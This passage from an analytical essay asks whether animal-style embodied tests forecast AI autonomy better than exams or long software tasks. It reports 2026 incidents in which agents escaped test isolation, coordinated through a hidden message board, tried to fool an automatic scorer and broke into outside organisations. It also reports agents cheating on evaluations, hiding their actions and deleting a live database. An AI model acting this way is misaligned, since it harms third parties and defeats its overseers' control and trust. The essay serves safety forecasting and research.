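The exam and the animal test, CheeseBench, track autonomous ability equally well across these six models. Only six of the 720 possible ways to order six models come this close to a given order, so both links are probably real. But a small change in one score would break the tie. If GPT-5.2 had scored one point higher on SWE-bench, which is five more problems out of 500, the exam would have been ahead by 1.00 to 0.83. If it had scored half a point lower, CheeseBench would have been ahead by the same margin. Six models from only two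 companies are not enough to determine which measure is better.

Because CheeseBench uses only text, a comparison with scores from real or simulated bodies might come out differently.

### Newer models are better at everything

Release date is also a good predictor. Ranking the six models by release date alone gives a correlation of 0.83 with SWE-bench and 0.94 with CheeseBench. Almost any measure that rises over time will correlate with autonomy, including the price of the computers that trained the model.

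One remedy is to hold the release date constant with a partial correlation:

r(xy, given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

After controlling for release order, SWE-bench scores have a partial correlation of 0.87 with CheeseBench scores and 0.85 with GPQA Diamond scores. Release date alone therefore doesn't explain either relationship, and the two correlations are nearly equal.

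Another remedy is to compare models of about the same age. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both date from around September 2026 and score about the same on the Remote Labor Index, which measures freelance work. In *Embodied First Exam*, however, GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many simulated robot tasks as Opus 5.5. Part of that lead may have come from the agent software, which had a large effect on GPT-6 Astra's score. Embodied and freelance scores do agree for Fable 5.2, which leads both the physical tasks of *WorldLeague* and the Remote Labor Index.

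The proposal requires animal scores to improve a forecast already based on exam scores, which is a stricter test than correlation. In the six-model table, GPQA ranks alone account for 89 percent of the variation in SWE-bench ranks. Adding CheeseBench raises this to 97 percent, but adding GPQA to CheeseBench gives exactly the same gain of 8 percentage points. With so few models, even random ranks would add about 3 points on average.

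A proper test would measure autonomy later than the other scores, perhaps by a year, because a warning should come before the thing it warns about. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, so a developer's models would have plenty of time to overtake one another. The testers would need to fix the animal tasks, the interfaces and the number of attempts in advance, then check the forecast on developers whose data they had not used to fit it.

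The biggest obstacle is the small number of models. If animal scores have a partial correlation of 0.5 with later autonomy after adjusting for exam scores and release date, it takes about 31 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the correlation is 0.3, it takes about 87. Fithian had only 26, and models from one company share so much of their training that they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models. So even if someone tested every model with a known horizon on a good set of animal tasks, they could detect only a strong advantage.

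A developer could avoid most of the confounding by giving one copy of a model extra training on embodied tasks, giving another copy the same amount of extra training on something else, and comparing the two on long projects. This would show whether embodied skill *causes* greater autonomy. The warning claim doesn't depend on causation, but a positive result would make the link much less likely to disappear when training methods change.

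### Long software tasks as a rival predictor

Besides exams and animal tests, forecasters can use long software tasks, which share many of the demands of unaided work and take place in the environment where a software agent would have to operate. The model with the higher software scores was also the better one for Epoch AI's own work, and no animal test has a comparable result so far.

Part of the case is circular, though. If METR's time horizon is used as the measure of autonomy, scores on software tasks will predict it well because it is itself measured on software tasks. A fair comparison would use a different measure of autonomy, such as the Remote Labor Index or the amount of help agents need in real projects.

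The essay *How to game the METR plot* argues that the horizon is close to an ordinary test score. It tries to derive models' horizons from their overall accuracy alone, and claims that a logistic curve almost guarantees exponential growth if each new model solves a few more tasks. The choice of curve does affect how steep progress looks, but the models still had to solve those extra tasks, which took many steps of real work, unlike an exam question.

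Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect individual time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

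Real work is a harder test than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the best model on September 1 would have had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. That is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes Naam takes from OpenAI's data on its own research work. However, Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from Epoch AI's index, as METR had not measured it, and OpenAI's staff may give their agents unusually difficult jobs.

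If the true gap is near that size, it affects forecast dates more than comparisons between models. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, so at METR's rate real work would lag the benchmark by just over two years. The models' ranking would stay the same as long as the gap was similar for all of them. However, Naam argues that real-world horizons are also growing more slowly. If so, the lag would keep growing.

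The gap is probably widest on tasks that nobody can check automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's ordinary tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas an agent on its own would have to decide what to work on and judge whether it had gone well.

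Animal tasks have the best chance of adding something here. A forager gets no instructions, has to work out what is worth doing, and often learns only much later whether it chose well. The OpenLife agents had a similar difficulty, as they were much worse at finding problems than at solving assigned ones. Most animal tests given to language models so far don't test this ability, because they name the goal in the prompt or reward the model within a few dozen steps. A foraging test with delayed rewards and no stated goal would probably have a better chance than another maze of improving on software tasks as a measure of autonomous ability.

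## The order in which abilities appeared, 2019 to 2026

Developers have released enough models since 2019 for a rough historical check of the proposal. If the necessity reading is right, good navigation and handling should have appeared before serious unauthorised acts by AI agents, but they did not.

| Ability | 2019–2022 | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level exam results | GPT-3: 44% on MMLU (2020) | GPT-4: 86% on MMLU (Mar 2023); o1 beats PhD holders on GPQA Diamond (Sep 2024) | gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Jul) | Claude Opus 4.7: 94% on GPQA Diamond |
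| Long software tasks done alone | GPT-2: 2 seconds | GPT-4: a few minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 50 minutes (Feb); Opus 4.5: 4 h 49 min (Nov) | Opus 4.6: about 12 hours (Feb); Mythos Preview: at least 16 hours (Mar) |
| Animal-like navigation and handling | best specialist agents score below most children in a simulated arena | general-purpose models fail most of the harder arena tasks | best model does 40% of a household robot's tasks, people 95% | no model completes an office loop (Jul); models steer a simulated humanoid to its goal but fail with laundry (Nov) |
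| Harmful or unauthorised autonomous acts | agents exploit loopholes in games | o1-preview gets round a broken hacking test through the system that runs it (Sep 2024) | a coding agent deletes a company's live database (Jul) | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models break into outside organisations during tests (Apr–Jul) |

The second row uses METR's time horizons. The figures for GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and the figure for Opus 4.5 comes from *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon*. The Mythos Preview estimate is much less certain, with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

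By June, cheating had made the horizon even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports. About two weeks later, agents running the same model took part in the largest incident of the summer.

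### Agents that went beyond their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on July 21. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), called it a "warning shot".

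Two METR researchers and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. One agent became a coordinator and handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

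The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and they aimed to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or crashed their own runs, to get information for the others. The attack therefore did not come from a drive to survive, and the agents maintained themselves poorly by animal standards.

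After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The prompt described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

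The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on.
- Mythos 5 suspected it, then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year 2026.
- A newer research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three isolated cases. It found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own.

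The UK AI Security Institute's problem in late July was different because it had deliberately turned on internet access. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes agents that sent malicious files to real people and left behind accounts that later agents could reuse. The agents did not break out of the test environment, but they went beyond what the test allowed. OpenAI (2026) adds that the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. In a separate test by the security company Irregular, an OpenAI model attacked a real website that happened to have the same name as a fictional target.

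All these incidents began in tests, usually with some safeguards switched off, although the outside systems and people were real. Other incidents happened in ordinary use. The coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 was working for a paying customer of the software company Replit. Later that year, Anthropic disclosed that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign. People chose the targets in that case, so it is better evidence of the model's abilities than of what it would do unprompted.

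### How often it happens

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests, took 24 from public documents, and received two anonymously from companies. It believes most of the public cases happened in real use. In 25 of the 44, the agent both overstepped its task and tried to hide something. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs.

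Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe 21 of these cases: 13 for Mythos Preview, seven for Opus 4.7 and one for Opus 4.6. These counts don't measure how often such cases occur, because developers choose which ones to describe and may watch a more capable model more closely.

The rates that do exist depend heavily on the situation:

| Test | What counted | Rate |
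|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review of its test runs | breaking into a real organisation | 6 of 141,006 runs (0.004%) |
| UK AI Security Institute, seven models | any action outside the test's scope | 10 of 122 runs (8%) |
| System card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | blackmail, in a fictional scenario written to provoke it | 84% of runs |

The 8 percent is an average over models with very different rates. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten out-of-scope runs, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, and the remaining five models had none. If the institute divided its 122 runs evenly among the seven models, Mythos 5 went out of scope in about half of its runs.

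The rate can also change sharply within a single test. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

Figures from ordinary use are weaker evidence. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* cites a newspaper report of nearly 700 real-world cases between October 2025 and March 2026, with a fivefold rise over the period. These are reported cases, so the number would grow with more users and publicity even if agents' behavior didn't change.

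### What the order implies

The argument against the necessity reading runs as follows:

1. By July 2026, AI agents had done unauthorised and harmful things to outside systems, in one case over several days, without human help.
2. Models of the same generation still failed at simple physical navigation.
3. If animal-level navigation had to come first, step 1 could not have happened while step 2 was true.
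4. So this degree of autonomy does not require animal-level navigation.

Opus 4.7 is the best evidence for step 2, because it was involved in one of the break-ins and did badly at detours and long routes in Berman and colleagues' robot tests.

However, the Opus 4.7 break-in was fairly modest. The model used basic techniques within single test runs, and it was looking for a target its testers had told it to attack. An internal OpenAI model carried out most of the sustained, coordinated attack, and nobody outside the company has tested that model on a robot. Berman and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos 5 either. No single model is therefore known to have both shown the most worrying behaviour in software and failed at navigation. It would be surprising if the OpenAI model could navigate as well as a rat, given how badly other models of its generation did, but step 2 is an inference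 in its case.

The gap may also have been short. By November, newer models could steer a simulated humanoid to its goal after practice. A single counterexample still refutes the necessity reading, but this result means the two abilities could easily have arrived in the other order if developers had put more effort into robots.

The order also reflects opportunity, since developers routinely give models a computer and ask them to break into things, but few models get a robot and weeks to practise. The dates in the table also depend on when somebody looked. Anthropic did not find its April incidents until July, so the last row may start earlier, which would strengthen the case against necessity.

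Exam results came before the break-ins, but their usefulness as a warning depends on which exam a forecaster picked. GPT-4 came close to expert level on MMLU 37 months before the first of Anthropic's break-ins, and o1 beat PhD holders on GPQA Diamond 19 months before it. Under the 24-month window that Kaminsky and colleagues used for currency crises, the MMLU result would count as a false alarm and the GPQA result as a good signal. Nobody had set either exam threshold in advance. By 2026 the leading models' scores were also too close to the maximum to show which models might cause trouble, or when.

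Software measures were still changing quickly. The time horizon grew roughly nineteenfold in about thirteen months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

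The evidence behind this judgement predates May 12, when an agent left the first message on OpenAI's board. METR also considered whether agents might attempt harmful acts and whether existing safeguards would stop them, neither of which is measured by a foraging score or an exam.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the security think tank IST, asks whether the leading laboratories have crossed a shared capability threshold. The timing makes this plausible, since models from two companies broke into outside systems within about three months. Any such threshold was probably in software skill, because nothing comparable had happened in robotics by then.

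### The agents still depended on human infrastructure

A defender of the animal proposal can reply that these acts were brief and relied on computers that people owned, powered and paid for. The second point is strong. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on July 12, after many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents had no computers of their own to move to. METR also judges that keeping a rogue deployment running against a serious effort to shut it down is well beyond the abilities agents have shown.

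"Brief" is less accurate, because OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, 68 days after the first message. In early July, engineers rebuilt the system that held the messages, which happened to wipe the board, but agents had a new one by July 8. No single agent lasted the full 68 days, but OpenAI kept starting new ones, and agents kept finding and sharing the same kinds of workaround.

If the reply is right, unauthorised activity should keep ending when developers stop the runs, until agents become much better at getting their own money, accounts and computing. Mythos 5 was still bad at this in Anthropic's test. It needed a phone number to open an email account and tried several ways to get money for the number, but failed. The OpenLife agents had a similar weakness.

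The reply would be wrong if an agent survived for months on computing it had obtained itself while the same model still got lost in a maze. Even if the reply holds, it supports testing self-maintenance in software more than testing navigation, because better navigation would not help an agent that cannot pay for a server.

### Physical harm may need physical skill

Another reply is that the incidents so far have been digital, and that AIs would need competent bodies to kill people or do without them altogether. This is convincing as a claim about a fully self-sufficient AI population, since the models that attacked Hugging Face could not have kept a single data centre running.

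It is much less convincing for physical harm, since an attack on a hospital's computers could kill people without any robot. An agent can also work through people, and agents in the UK institute's test had already tried to manipulate strangers. Berman and colleagues point out that even to use a robot, a model needs only "access to a competent controller", not the ability to drive the joints itself.

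On this view, serious incidents should stay digital until models score higher on robot tasks, and the models that do best on those tasks should be the first to cause physical harm without human accomplices. The prediction fails if an agent causes deaths or major physical damage through software alone. It would also be weakened if the first harmful robots ran on mediocre models with excellent ready-made controllers, because the models' animal-task scores would then have been poor predictors of the harm.

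### Software as a kind of body

The third reply is that the agents may have had embodied skill after all. A software agent perceives its surroundings by reading files and acts on them by running commands. After Mythos 5 failed to get a phone number, it went back and found an email provider that did not require one, which psychologists would call a detour if it happened in a maze. The OpenAI agents searched unfamiliar systems, warned one another when their environments were about to reset, and divided up the work. Opus 4.7 had also beaten the estimated rodent average on CheeseBench, so it arguably did reach animal level in text.

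This reply risks making the proposal circular, as does counting server rental as foraging. It also removes the original contrast between animal skills and what AI developers already test. If a computer counts as a body, METR's long software tasks are embodied tests, and forecasters have been using them since 2025.

The reply makes a useful prediction if testers fix the tasks beforehand. They could write software versions of animal problems, such as finding the way back through an unfamiliar network, storing supplies before a shortage, or noticing overnight changes. Scores on these tasks should predict unauthorised or long-lasting activity better than scores on ordinary programming tasks of the same length. If they don't, the comparison with animals adds nothing in software.

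Anthropic's incidents suggest including the ability to tell a real environment from a simulated one. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, which led to real damage. The newer research model worked out that its target was real and stopped. Better perception of its surroundings may therefore make an agent safer in some situations, as well as more capable. But it may not always make an agent safer, since Opus 4.7 attacked systems that it knew were real.

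### Regulators and safety frameworks

Official responses to the incidents have dealt with containment and risk assessment, not the kind of skill the models had. In October, the European Commission asked both companies for more information about the breaches, including whether organisations in the EU had been affected, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

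Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3 percent of yearly sales.

The Commission's legal position is uncertain because the EU's AI Act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the law reaches. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

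Developers' own safety frameworks say which abilities should trigger stronger safeguards. In their 2025 versions, none of the three best-known frameworks had a threshold for navigation, robot control or any other embodied skill:

- **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy** had thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research. Its checkpoint for autonomy was the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.
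- **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework** tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It listed long-range autonomy and self-replication as areas for further research.
- **Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework** covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, as well as reasoning that could help a model undermine human control.

Companies often revise these documents, and OpenAI said in July that it would review the Hugging Face incident under its framework. No model that Berman and colleagues tested would have met an embodied threshold of "completes a loop of an office corridor" before the summer's break-ins.

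Berman and colleagues recommend that safety tests for physical risks treat a model's level of access as a core part of the system. A developer could follow this recommendation without measuring animal-level skill, for example by requiring extra checks whenever a model can command a robot or laboratory machine. Anthropic has since begun previewing a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices, starting with a few research laboratories and manufacturers.
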